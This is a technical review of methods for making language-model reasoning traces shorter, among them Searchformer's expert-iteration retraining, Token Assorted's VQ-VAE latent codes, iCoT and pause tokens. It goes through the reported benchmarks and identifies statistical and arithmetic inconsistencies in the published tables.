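Retraining helps little when Searchformer finds a correct plan that is longer than necessary. Its traces for these plans are still longer than A*'s, though by less than before retraining. The selection rule excludes such answers, so the model never trains on concise versions of them. They make up less than 5% of answers, and including them barely changes the average trace length for correct plans.

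### From expert iteration to language models

The workshop abstract calls the retraining "expert iterations", and Su and colleagues liken it to two earlier methods. In expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced in 2017, a tree search guided by a network finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to imitate those moves and guides the next, stronger search. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a language model writes out its reasoning on many questions and is then fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Searchformer uses the same loop as STaR but also filters for length. STaR is meant to produce more correct answers, whereas Searchformer starts from a model that is usually right within 64 attempts and tries to shorten its reasoning traces.

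The same filter works on ordinary language models, though selection alone shortens their answers only modestly. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each training question from each of five small models, then fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct answers. Answers became 13% shorter on GSM8K and 10% shorter on MATH, which has harder problems, with little change in average accuracy.

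Shortening the answers further by sampling more takes a lot of compute. Munkhbat and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of samples adds only about the same fixed reduction in length. Putting eight concise, human-written solutions in the prompt shortened the sampled answers more than choosing the shortest correct answer out of 256 did. When they combined selection with concise examples written by GPT-4o, the fine-tuned models' answers were about 30% shorter on average. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.4% on MATH but fell from 78.1% to 75.9% on GSM8K.

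Recent reasoning models write much longer traces, which leaves more to cut. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) retrained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, in two rounds. Each round sampled four answers to each of 3,000 problems and kept the two shortest correct ones. For 9% of the training data, the model instead read its own four attempts and worked out the answer again. On 8,983 new problems, with a limit of about 32,000 reasoning tokens, the retrained model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before retraining.

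Lorup also measured which part of the trace retraining removed. He interrupted each trace every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer immediately. In the original model, between 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after the answer had stopped changing, depending on the set of problems. This last part accounted for 86% of the tokens that retraining saved. An A* trace has no such part, because the search ends as soon as it reaches the goal. Searchformer can only shorten the search itself, which may be why it saves less.

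A simple stopping rule worked less well than retraining. When Lorup stopped the original model after three identical answers in a row, the model lost 9.2 points on the hardest set. Retraining also hurt performance on that set, but only when the model had more room to reason. With traces of up to 80,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 49, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Fifteen of the 25 were in competition mathematics, where the original model's long traces often reached a correct answer late. The savings also depend on how long a model's traces are to begin with. The same recipe saved only 1% to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes shorter traces.

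Other groups build the preference for short answers into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score then has to balance length against correctness. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sets the target length for each problem to that of the shortest correct answer in the sample, or to the average length if every answer is wrong. When it instead used the length of the shortest answer for problems with no correct answers, training collapsed within 100 steps, even though the score still rewarded correctness. Searchformer avoids a similar problem by using A*'s original trace whenever none of the model's answers is optimal.

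A length penalty can also remove steps that a hard problem needs. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on total length cut the average answer from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 and left accuracy slightly higher than the original model's. A fixed penalty on every step produced the shortest answers, but accuracy fell substantially, especially on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. An adaptive penalty did best, averaging 46.5% accuracy and 4,367 tokens per answer. Opedal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained small Llama models to write logical proofs. Rewarding only correct proofs gave the highest accuracy, while rewards based on A* reduced unnecessary steps but lowered accuracy somewhat.

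One response is to let the user decide how strongly to favor short traces. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gave each attempt during reinforcement learning an effort level, and reduced the penalty per token exponentially as the level rose. Users of the finished model choose the level, which makes its traces shorter or longer without a hard limit on tokens.

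## Replacing the first reasoning steps with latent codes

Searchformer's bootstrapping and Dualformer's random deletions shorten a trace without changing its vocabulary, while Token Assorted adds new tokens. For mathematics, Su and colleagues gave a language model 1,024 of these tokens, called latent codes, and trained it to begin its reasoning in codes and continue in ordinary text. Each code replaces 16 text tokens. A small separate network first learns the codes from examples of reasoning, and the language model then learns to write them.

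### How a chunk of text becomes a code

The separate network is a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). Like other autoencoders, it compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed form. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the VQ-VAE for images, video and speech in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their speech version compressed recordings 64-fold, and the rebuilt recordings kept the original words but not the intonation. A code for reasoning text should likewise keep the substance of a step but not its wording.

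Su and colleagues' version processes a text in four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into chunks of 16 tokens.
2. The encoder, a transformer with two layers, turns each chunk into a vector $\bar{x}$, which is a list of numbers.
3. The network replaces $\bar{x}$ with the nearest vector in the codebook, a table of learned vectors. The position of that vector in the table is the chunk's code.
4. The decoder, also a two-layer transformer, takes the chosen vectors and tries to write out the original text. It also gets a vector $g(P)$ that summarises the prompt $P$.

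In symbols, the lookup in step 3 is

$$q(\bar{x}) = \arg\min_{e_i \in E} \lVert e_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the codebook and the $e_i$ are its vectors. To take an invented case with only two numbers per vector, let the codebook contain code 1 at (0, 0), code 2 at (1, 0) and code 3 at (0, 2). If the encoder turns a chunk into (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 3.53, so the chunk becomes code 2.

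A choice among 1,024 codes carries ten bits of information, less than one bit per text token. Many different chunks must therefore share a code, and the decoder must get most details, such as names and numbers, from the prompt.

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = -\log p\left(X \mid f_{\text{dec}}(q(\bar{X}),\, g(P))\right) + \sum_i \lVert \mathrm{sg}(\bar{x}_i) - q(\bar{x}_i) \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i \lVert \bar{x}_i - \mathrm{sg}(q(\bar{x}_i)) \rVert^2$$

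Here $X$ is the whole text, $\bar{X}$ is the list of its chunk vectors, and $f_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder. The operator sg, for stop-gradient, makes the training program treat whatever is inside it as fixed. (Both papers print the first term without the minus sign that minimisation requires.)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is large when the decoder gives the original text a low probability. It trains both the decoder and the encoder. The second term, the VQ loss, moves the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output. In the invented example, it would move code 2 from (1, 0) towards (0.8, 0.3). The third term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the codebook vector, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Van den Oord and colleagues explain that without this term, the encoder's outputs can keep growing if the codebook learns too slowly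 to follow them. They used a $\beta$ of 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results.

The lookup complicates training, which needs gradients. These show how a small change in each weight would change the loss, but a small change in the encoder's output usually doesn't change which code is chosen. The program therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as if the lookup weren't there.

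Su and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each benchmark, for 100,000 steps on batches of 32. The codebook had 64 entries for logic puzzles, 512 for a maze task and 1,024 for mathematics. The autoencoder learned from whole texts, including prompts and answers, but the team used it to convert only the reasoning between them into codes. It has 50 million parameters, which is small beside the Llama models, and is needed only to prepare their training data. Once trained, a language model generates the codes itself, like any other tokens.

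### Fine-tuning on traces that begin in code

To prepare a training example, a program replaces the first $m$ tokens of the trace with their codes and leaves the rest as text. With $r$ text tokens per code, the new example is

$$\tilde{X} = P \oplus (z_1, \dots, z_{m/r},\, c_{m+1}, \dots, c_{t}) \oplus S$$

where $\oplus$ joins sequences, the $z$ are codes, the $c$ are the tokens of a trace of length $t$, and $S$ is the answer. Two extra tokens mark where the codes begin and end.

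With $m = 128$, a 200-token trace shrinks to 82 tokens, made up of 8 codes that replace the first 128 tokens, 2 markers, and the remaining 72 text tokens. With $m = 16$, the same trace shrinks to 187 tokens, made up of 1 code, 2 markers and 184 text tokens.

The language model then trains on these mixed sequences with next-token prediction. Because the codes are new to the model, Su and colleagues vary $m$ between examples. For each one, they pick a cap from 0, 72, 128, 160, 192, 224 and 256, then draw $m$ uniformly from the multiples of 16 between 0 and that cap. (The paper describes all the caps as multiples of 16, but 72 isn't one.) If every cap is equally likely, 23% of the examples stay entirely in text, and the average $m$ for long traces is about 73 tokens, or between four and five codes.

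At test time the model decides how many codes to write. The paper's sample answers open with one to five codes. In one problem, the model had to work out how many days Mark must work at $10 a day to buy a $300 bike if he already has $50. It wrote a single code, continued with "need to calculate how much more money he needs", and did all the arithmetic in text, so the code evidently replaced an opening phrase.

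### A maze with keys and two logic tests

Su and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial tasks. In one, the key-finding maze, an agent must reach a goal behind locked doors by fetching keys of the matching colours, carrying only one at a time. They trained a small T5-style transformer from random weights on 100,000 such mazes. They counted a maze as solved if at least one of ten sampled answers reached the goal by permitted moves, even if the route was not the shortest.

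ProntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic questions about invented categories, such as "Is every yumpus a rempus?" ProsQA is harder because it has more misleading paths between the categories. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, and took one answer per question. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

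| Task | Solution-only | Complete-trace | Latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-finding maze | 3% (645) | 43% (1,312) | 62.8% (375) |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% (3.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 100% (7.7) |
| ProsQA | 76.7% (8.2) | 77.5% (49.4) | 96.2% (10.9) |

The gains over the complete-trace model are 19.8 points on the maze and 18.7 on ProsQA, although the paper's text reports 15 and 17.5.

The maze result is hard to interpret. Under the paper's method, codes replace at most 256 tokens of a trace with 18, which saves 238 tokens, yet the responses shrank by 937. They became shorter than those of the solution-only model, which writes no trace. Su and colleagues say they used the same replacement strategy in all their experiments and do not explain the discrepancy. The trace they print for one maze also differs from Searchformer's. Its 51 clauses list the cells of the final route in order, with no dead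 ends, and the answer then lists the same route again. In that example, the codes would compress an early copy of the answer rather than a record of a search.

On the logic tests, the responses are so short that the model must have written almost no reasoning in text. On ProsQA, its responses were less than three tokens longer than the solution-only model's. The training recipe makes this likely, because most values of $m$ exceed the length of a ProsQA trace, in which case codes replace the whole trace.

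The ProsQA gain is large, but it shows little about codes in particular. Token Assorted's solution-only and complete-trace scores and token counts on both logic tests are identical to those in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which introduced Coconut. That paper also lists two methods that beat the codes' 96.2% on ProsQA, both missing from Token Assorted's table. Coconut, which reasons in internal vectors, scored 97.0%, and iCoT scored 98.2% with no trace left.

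If Su and colleagues copied the baseline scores, the training times differed too. The Coconut paper used 50 passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 7,000 steps on ProsQA, while Su and colleagues trained the model with codes for 16,000 steps.

### Mathematics with Llama models

In the main experiments, Su and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, on MetaMathQA. Its 395,000 questions are derived from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, for instance by rephrasing or reversing the original questions. Su and colleagues had a Llama model with 405 billion parameters write the worked answers, then trained each of the three smaller models for one pass through the data.

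The team then tested the models on MATH, GSM8K and five other collections: 2,818 university textbook problems (College-Math), 1,000 school problems (DeepMind-Math), 675 competition problems (OlympiadBench), 800 problems that apply theorems (TheoremQA), and 30 questions from the 2023 Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven tests, each counting equally. The complete-trace model in the table is the chain-of-thought baseline.

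| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B | Tokens per answer, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% | Not given |
| iCoT | 7.7% | 11.7% | 18.3% | 363 |
| Pause tokens | 2.1% | 14.8% | 25.9% | 480 |
| Complete-trace | 13.6% | 25.8% | 33.4% | 579 |
| Latent codes | 17.4% | 28.7% | 37.9% | 514 |

(For the complete-trace and latent-code models at 1B and 3B, the averages printed in the paper are about half a point away from the mean of the scores beside them, so the table gives the recalculated mean. The paper's table of response lengths repeats the accuracy scores in the solution-only rows by mistake.)

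The models with codes beat the complete-trace models at every size, by 3.8, 2.9 and 4.5 points, although the paper's text gives the last gain as 5.3. Their answers were also shorter, by about 11% for the 8B model and 20% to 21% for the two smaller models. The average reduction over the three sizes is the 17% given in the paper's abstract.

The codes cannot account for all of this saving. On OlympiadBench, the 3B model's answers shrank by 334 tokens on average, nearly 100 more than the codes can save if the model writes no more codes than its training examples contained. The text after the codes must have become shorter too. Some of that may come from higher accuracy, since a model that goes wrong on a hard problem often keeps writing for a long time.

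### The Gaokao score and a second training set

In their abstract, Su and colleagues cite one gain for each model size: 4.2 points on MATH for the 1B model, 4.1 on GSM8K for the 3B model, and 13.3 on the Gaokao questions for the 8B model. The Gaokao gain is the largest but rests on the least evidence, because the test has only 30 questions and 13.3 points is a difference of four, nine right against five. Suppose the model with codes solved the same five questions as the other model and four more. If the two models were equally good and each of those four questions was equally likely to favour either one, all four would still favour the same model one time in eight.

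Because each test counts equally in the average, these four questions also strongly affect the overall result. Without the Gaokao set, the 8B model's gain falls from 4.5 points to 3.0 and the 3B model's from 2.9 to 2.3. The 1B model's gain rises slightly, because both of its versions got three of the 30 Gaokao questions right.

A gain of about three points on the other tests is harder to dismiss. The 8B model improved from 80.1% to 84.1% on GSM8K, or about 50 more correct answers out of roughly 1,300. It also gained 4.3 points on MATH. But the tables contain no margins of error, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the team trained the same model again.

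An appendix repeats the 8B experiment with another training set, DART-MATH, which concentrates on difficult questions.

| Test | MetaMathQA, complete-trace | MetaMathQA, codes | DART-MATH, complete-trace | DART-MATH, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.9% | 37.2% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepMind-Math | 39.3% | 41.3% | 47.8% | 44.7% |
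| College-Math | 41.9% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| TheoremQA | 15.8% | 18.4% | 21.2% | 20.3% |
| Average | 33.4% | 37.9% | 40.4% | 40.8% |

Codes give almost no advantage on DART-MATH. They raise the average score by 0.4 points but lower scores on three of the seven tests, and without the Gaokao questions the models with and without codes both average 42.1%. Switching the training data from MetaMathQA to DART-MATH raised the complete-trace model's average by 7.0 points, more than codes did on either dataset. Codes may have made up for some weakness in MetaMathQA that DART-MATH doesn't share.

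The answers still became shorter, from 529 tokens to 453, a 14% reduction (the paper reports 16%). On DART-MATH, the method shortens the trace without losing accuracy. The evidence that it improves accuracy comes from one training set.

### Choosing what to replace

Su and colleagues replaced only part of each trace with latent codes, starting from the left and varying the amount at random. They tested three alternatives to this method on the MetaMathQA data. The first turned the whole trace into codes. The second cut the trace into chunks of 16 tokens and gave each chunk a 50% chance of being replaced, so that codes and text alternated irregularly. The third was a curriculum that replaced 16 more tokens in each of eight passes through the data.

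| Replacement | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $m$ tokens, with $m$ random | 17.4% | 28.7% | 37.9% |
| Scattered chunks | 16.5% | 23.4% | 36.3% |
| Curriculum | 7.7% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Whole trace | 5.6% | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| None (complete-trace) | 13.6% | 25.8% | 33.4% |

(The 8B averages are the paper's own. Several of the printed averages for the smaller models don't match the scores they summarise, in one case by 2.9 points, so those columns give recalculated means.)

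Keeping some text is clearly important, since replacing the whole trace cut the 8B model's accuracy by more than half. Su and colleagues suggest that the remaining text helps the model connect the codes with the language it already knows. GPT-2 managed without any remaining text on the logic tests, but those traces were short and formulaic, and one of 64 codes may have been enough to describe a chunk. Even a ten-bit code can't hold the intermediate results of a long calculation.

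The evidence for left-to-right replacement is weaker than the average scores suggest. At 8B, scattered replacement did better on four of the seven tests (MATH, DeepMind-Math, College-Math and TheoremQA). Its average was lower only because it scored 16.6% on the 30 Gaokao questions, against 30.0% for left-to-right replacement. Without Gaokao, scattered replacement leads by 39.7% to 39.2%. Left-to-right replacement has a real advantage at 3B, where the scattered version did worse than the model with no codes, and a small one at 1B. Su and colleagues guess that a fixed pattern is easier to learn when a model has limited capacity and little data, which fits the 8B result but not the small gap at 1B.

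Later methods choose which parts of the reasoning to replace based on their content. *HybridCoT* keeps critical tokens such as mathematical operations in text and compresses the rest. *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao et al., 2026) replaces low-entropy steps, where the model has little doubt about what comes next, and then uses reinforcement learning to teach it when to switch. Both avoid a risk of always replacing the first tokens of a trace, which may contain something the model needs to write out. This risk is small in solutions that open by restating the question, as many in MetaMathQA seem to.

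The test of random $m$ against a curriculum is less controlled, because the curriculum ran for eight passes instead of one and used the same amount of replacement for every example in a pass. Su and colleagues say that the curriculum gradually replaces the entire trace, but eight passes of 16 tokens cover only 128 tokens, and a typical MATH answer in these experiments has about 600. They also write that the curriculum bridges codes and text "very well", although its score is close to that of full replacement. They seem not to have tried the simplest comparison, a fixed $m$ for all examples, so the ablation cannot isolate the benefit of randomness.

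The amount of text per code matters less. Su and colleagues varied it on the 3B model:

| Text tokens per code | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No codes | 25.8% | 643 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 596 |
| 16 | 28.7% | 514 |
| 32 | 28.4% | 481 |

Token Assorted calls 16 tokens per code a "sweet spot", but its accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than with 32, which gives shorter answers. Even with two tokens per code, which compresses very little, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, so some of the benefit seems to come from training on sequences that mix codes and text rather than from shortening them.

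### Two rival ways to drop the text

Besides complete traces and solutions alone, Su and colleagues compared their models with two earlier methods that let a model compute without writing out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, presented iCoT, or implicit chain of thought. It starts from a model that writes complete traces and deletes more tokens from the left of each trace as training goes on. At step $t$, the number deleted is

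$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\, \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to remove per pass. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues clear the optimiser's running statistics whenever another token goes. They also delete one or more extra tokens in 2% of cases, to prepare the model for the next stage.

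With this method, GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while the same model trained only on answers got none right. It answered 11 times as fast as a model that wrote the steps out. The method was less successful on word problems. Mistral 7B, an open model about the same size as the largest Llama here, scored 51% on GSM8K with the method, 68% with a written trace and 38% with neither.

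In Token Assorted, iCoT looks much worse. Llama 8B scored 29.6% on GSM8K with it, about the same as the 30% Deng and colleagues got from GPT-2, which is about a seventieth of the size. The training data probably explain much of this. Deng and colleagues' GSM8K traces have a median of about 20 tokens, while answers from the Llama model trained on complete traces run to about 210. With DART-MATH as the training set, the iCoT score doubled to 61.8%. The iCoT models trained on MetaMathQA still wrote hundreds of tokens per answer, so they had not internalised the whole trace. The comparison shows that iCoT does badly on long prose solutions under this schedule, but not how well a carefully tuned version would do.

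The other competing method uses pause tokens. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added copies of one meaningless, learnable token after the prompt and ignored the model's output until the last copy. Each pause adds no information but gives the network another position for computation before it answers. Their one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when it was trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, though its GSM8K score rose only one point, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and the GSM8K score fell.

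Su and colleagues used Llama models that had been pretrained without pauses, a setting in which Goyal and colleagues had found pauses less effective. Even so, the 8B pause baseline had the best score on MATH, 39.6% against 37.2% for the codes, with answers about 100 tokens shorter. It also nearly matched the complete-trace model on GSM8K. But on the harder unfamiliar tests it scored only 1.3% on OlympiadBench and 4.0% on TheoremQA, both below the solution-only model.

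Su and colleagues do not discuss this odd pattern. The pause model may have overfit to the two sources of its training data, or the scoring may have been faulty. Its Gaokao scores of 2.0%, 4.1% and 6.1% suggest some irregularity, because none of them matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30. They would fit one, two and three correct answers out of 49.

### Why codes might improve accuracy

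Su and colleagues argue that their models became more accurate because compressing part of the reasoning lets a model concentrate on the tokens that matter. Their evidence is an analysis of attention weights, which set how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one.

Token Assorted compares the attention of the model with codes and the complete-trace model on the question about Mark's bike and on one that asks for the difference between 120% of 30 and 130% of 20. It averages the weights in the last attention layer over the attention heads, adds up the attention that each prompt token received, and divides by the average over all tokens. The model with codes gave more weight than the complete-trace model to numbers such as 120, 50 and 300 and to words that imply an operation, such as "earns".

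Two questions are far too few to support a general explanation. The complete-trace model also got the bike question wrong, answering 35 days instead of 25 after adding the $50 that Mark already had to the price instead of subtracting it. The difference in attention there may simply reflect that one model set up the problem correctly and the other didn't. High attention to a number also doesn't prove that the number influenced the answer. To test that, the team could have changed the attention weights and checked whether accuracy changed.

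A simpler explanation is that random replacement makes the training data more varied. The model has to continue a solution from many starting points, often without the exact wording of the earlier steps, which may stop it from relying on superficial cues. The gain with two tokens per code and the good performance of scattered replacement at 8B are both compatible with this explanation. It might also explain the lack of a gain on DART-MATH, if that dataset is already varied enough.

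An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the random schedule but removing the information from the codes, for example by replacing all 1,024 with one meaningless token. Token Assorted does not report such a test. The Coconut paper reports a similar one for its own method, with results that depend on the task. On ProsQA, replacing the internal vectors with blank pause tokens lowered accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%, so the content of the hidden steps made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the same substitution lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 24.1%.

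## Comparing accuracy fairly when traces differ in length

A claim that shorter traces don't reduce accuracy depends on comparing two models, which can mislead. The score may not show how often a single answer is right. One model may have used far more computation than the other. The baseline may be weak, and a method has often been tested only by its inventors.

### Find out how often a single answer is right

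The optimal-of-64 rate gives a model 64 chances at each task. If each answer is optimal with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is optimal is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 64$, this comes to 96%, so a model that fails 19 times out of 20 would look almost perfect.

Real answers are not independent in this way. The program draws each one separately, but all 64 come from the same network given the same maze. If the network assigns a high probability to a wrong route, it will probably produce that route repeatedly. Suppose a model always finds the optimal plan in 5% of mazes and never finds it in the others. Its answers are still optimal 5% of the time overall, but its optimal-of-64 rate is also 5%, not the 96% that independence would give. The optimal-of-64 rate therefore can't be converted into the accuracy of a single answer.

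Real models fall between these extremes. In Sokoban, 56.3% of the answers from Lehnert and colleagues' smallest complete-trace model were optimal. If the model had had that same chance on every puzzle, it would almost never have produced 64 answers to a puzzle without an optimal one, but this happened on about 9% of the puzzles.

Su and colleagues also required at least three optimal answers out of 64 instead of one, which helps separate competence from luck. A model with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt at every task would drop from 96% to 63% under the stricter rule. Their solution-only model dropped only from 30.0% to 26.0% on 30×30 mazes. It would have dropped to 0.6% if its chance had been the same on every maze, so it evidently solves some mazes repeatedly and never solves most of them. Dualformer's slow mode, in which the model writes a shortened trace before its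 plan, dropped from 97.6% to 93.2%. Dualformer looks more dependable than the complete-trace model because it lost 4.4 points, compared with 10.9.

An average over all the answers would be more informative still. Both papers report a score called success weighted by cost, but they define it differently. Let $c^*$ be the cost of an optimal plan and $c_i$ the cost of the plan in answer $i$. In the Dualformer paper, the score for one task is

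$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathbb{1}[\text{plan } i \text{ is correct}]\,\frac{c^*}{c_i}$$

Lehnert and colleagues use only the best of the 64 plans. In a hypothetical maze whose shortest route has 40 moves, a model might produce one optimal path, 31 correct paths of 50 moves and 32 paths that run through walls. Using only the best plan gives the model a perfect score of 1, while averaging over all 64 gives it $(1 + 31 \times 0.8)/64$, or 0.40.

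Even the averaged score doesn't distinguish invalid plans from valid ones that are too long. A score of 0.9 could mean that 90% of the plans are optimal and the rest invalid, or that every plan is valid but 11% longer than optimal.

The published values also don't fit the formula. In fast mode, where Dualformer answers without a trace, it found at least three correct paths for 85.7% of the 30×30 mazes and one or two for another 6.1%. A maze with at most two correct answers can score no more than 2/64, so the average can't exceed 0.86, but the paper reports 0.906. Nearly every row in its main tables breaks the same limit, and most of the values would fit the best-of-64 version. Su and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that each individual plan is close to optimal, but the scores can't show that if they describe only the best plan.

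One baseline row has another error. For the complete-trace model on 30×30 mazes, the table gives a cost-weighted score of 0.964, although the model solved only 95.9% of the mazes. Neither formula allows a score higher than the fraction solved. The row for 15×15 mazes has the same score and the same average of 7.60 different correct paths. The paper's criticism that Searchformer finds only 7.6 different paths on the largest mazes may therefore rest on a copying error.

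The usefulness of a best-of-64 score also depends on the task. A program can discard maze paths that hit walls and keep the shortest of the rest, so a user can benefit from 64 tries. Few mathematics problems come with such a checker, and without one the accuracy of a single answer matters most. Single-answer and best-of-many scores can differ greatly. The Llama-3-8B baseline in the Dualformer paper solved 19.7% of the MATH test with one answer per problem, and 62.7% when one correct answer out of 20 was enough.

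### Give both models the same compute

Equal numbers of answers don't mean equal effort. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the operations needed to generate $N$ answers of $T$ tokens each as

$$C = N L\left[\,T\left(2d^2 + 2d\,d_{kv} + 3d\,d_{ff}\right) + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the vectors that pass between them, and $d_{kv}$ and $d_{ff}$ are the sizes of two inner parts of each layer. The first term in the brackets grows in proportion to the length of the answer, and the second grows with the square of that length.

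Because of the second term, one long answer takes more operations than several short ones with the same total length. Qin and colleagues' 17-million-parameter model has 8 layers, with $d = 512$, $d_{kv} = 128$ and $d_{ff} = 1024$. By this formula, a single trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 107 billion operations, while sixteen answers of 256 tokens take about 75 billion in total.

In the Sokoban experiments, the complete-trace model leads the solution-only model by about six points, but it also uses far more tokens. Its traces average 3,600 tokens, while the plan in the printed example has 39. If that plan is typical, one answer with a trace uses as many tokens as about 93 answers without one. With the same token budget, the solution-only model could make nearly 6,000 attempts at each puzzle instead of 64. The extra attempts might help little, because the model's answers are so repetitive.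 Its 64 answers contained an average of 1.24 different correct plans.

Dualformer allows a cleaner test because the same network can answer with or without a trace. On 30×30 mazes the trace is clearly worth its length, raising the optimal-of-64 rate from 80.0% in fast mode to 97.6% in slow mode. On Sokoban it seems to add nothing. The fast-mode table lists 97.3% of puzzles as optimally solved but only 94.8% as solved, which is impossible because every optimal plan also solves the puzzle. If the two columns were swapped by mistake, fast mode found optimal plans for 94.8% of the puzzles, compared with 94.5% for slow mode, whose traces averaged 1,482 tokens.

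A fair comparison should also account for training effort. Dualformer's training deletes each part of a trace with a set probability. Su and colleagues tried three sets of these probabilities for each domain and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The complete-trace baseline has no such probabilities to tune, so Dualformer had a modest tuning advantage. Their tables also lack margins of error, whereas Lehnert and colleagues repeated their training runs and published the spread.

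A method that costs extra to build pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C_{\text{build}}}{C_{\text{long}} - C_{\text{short}}}$$

answers, where the denominator is the compute saved on each answer. For Searchformer's bootstrapping, $n$ is about 110 million if tokens stand in for compute. Token Assorted's compressor is much cheaper. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes two. If a text has 600 tokens, training the 50-million-parameter autoencoder on 3.2 million texts took about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The largest Llama model saves 65 tokens per answer, or about $10^{12}$ operations, so the autoencoder would pay for itself after roughly 550,000 answers. A popular service could reach that number quickly.

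### Written search against many short attempts

Qin and colleagues ran the equal-compute comparison that the FAIR papers lack, but on different puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once, and there are 1,152 possible search paths. The Sudoku puzzles had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

The team solved both with depth-first search, which follows one line of choices to its end before going back to try another. It then trained two models for each puzzle from random weights: a search model that learned to write out the whole search, including wrong turns, and a direct model that learned to write only the steps that led to the solution. In the test, the search model wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model used its budget to write many short answers and passed if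 any was right. Each test had 200 new problems.

The results went opposite ways. The direct model won on CountDown at every budget, and the search model won on Sudoku.

Part of the explanation is the quality of the search. The depth-first search solved only 57% of the CountDown problems, because it used a rule of thumb to prune branches and sometimes pruned the right one. A model that copies this search copies its failures too. With the full 4,096 tokens, the search model solved 102 of the 200 problems, and larger versions, up to 144 million parameters, did no better. The direct model, which had no procedure to copy, kept improving with size. In Sudoku the search solved about 98% of the puzzles, so a model that imitated it could reach a much higher accuracy.

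Depth seems to matter as well. A CountDown solution takes three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. When Qin and colleagues made CountDown deeper by chaining two problems together, the direct model's lead shrank, and the search model overtook it at some budgets. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells of each puzzle. This reduced the search model's lead with 38 million parameters, but the results with 17 million were unclear.

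Qin and colleagues guessed that the CountDown model could look one step ahead without writing the step down, so they removed the last step of each search branch from the training traces. The new model solved 124 problems, up from 102. It solved 41 that the original had missed and failed on 19 that the original had solved. (The paper describes the new set of solved problems as a superset of the old one, which the 19 failures contradict.) If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Some of the gain may come from the token limit, since shorter branches leave room for more search.

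Reinforcement learning then changed the ranking. The search model reached nearly 70% at full length, well above the algorithm it had learned from. The direct model solved about 42% of the problems on its first try, but its answers had lost much of their variety, and further tries added little. Comparing the models at one answer each could therefore favour a different one than comparing them at 64 each.

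These findings apply only partly to A*. A* always finds a shortest path, so a model that imitates it faces no ceiling like CountDown's 57%. Mazes and Sokoban also need long sequences of moves, and both facts make them more like Sudoku, where written search did better. But the direct model's success on CountDown shows that, with equal compute, written search can do worse than guesses that each take little compute. Traces help only a little in Sokoban, so the same could plausibly happen there.

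The direct model also needed a checker to benefit from many attempts. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common CountDown answer instead of accepting any correct one, many attempts did about as well as one.

### Look for results from other groups

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of Dualformer or Token Assorted. The closest work on mazes, *Beyond Semantics* (2025), trained models on A* traces to test whether the content of the traces matters, not how much accuracy is lost by shortening them. Several 2026 papers test codes similar to Token Assorted's but don't use Token Assorted as a baseline.

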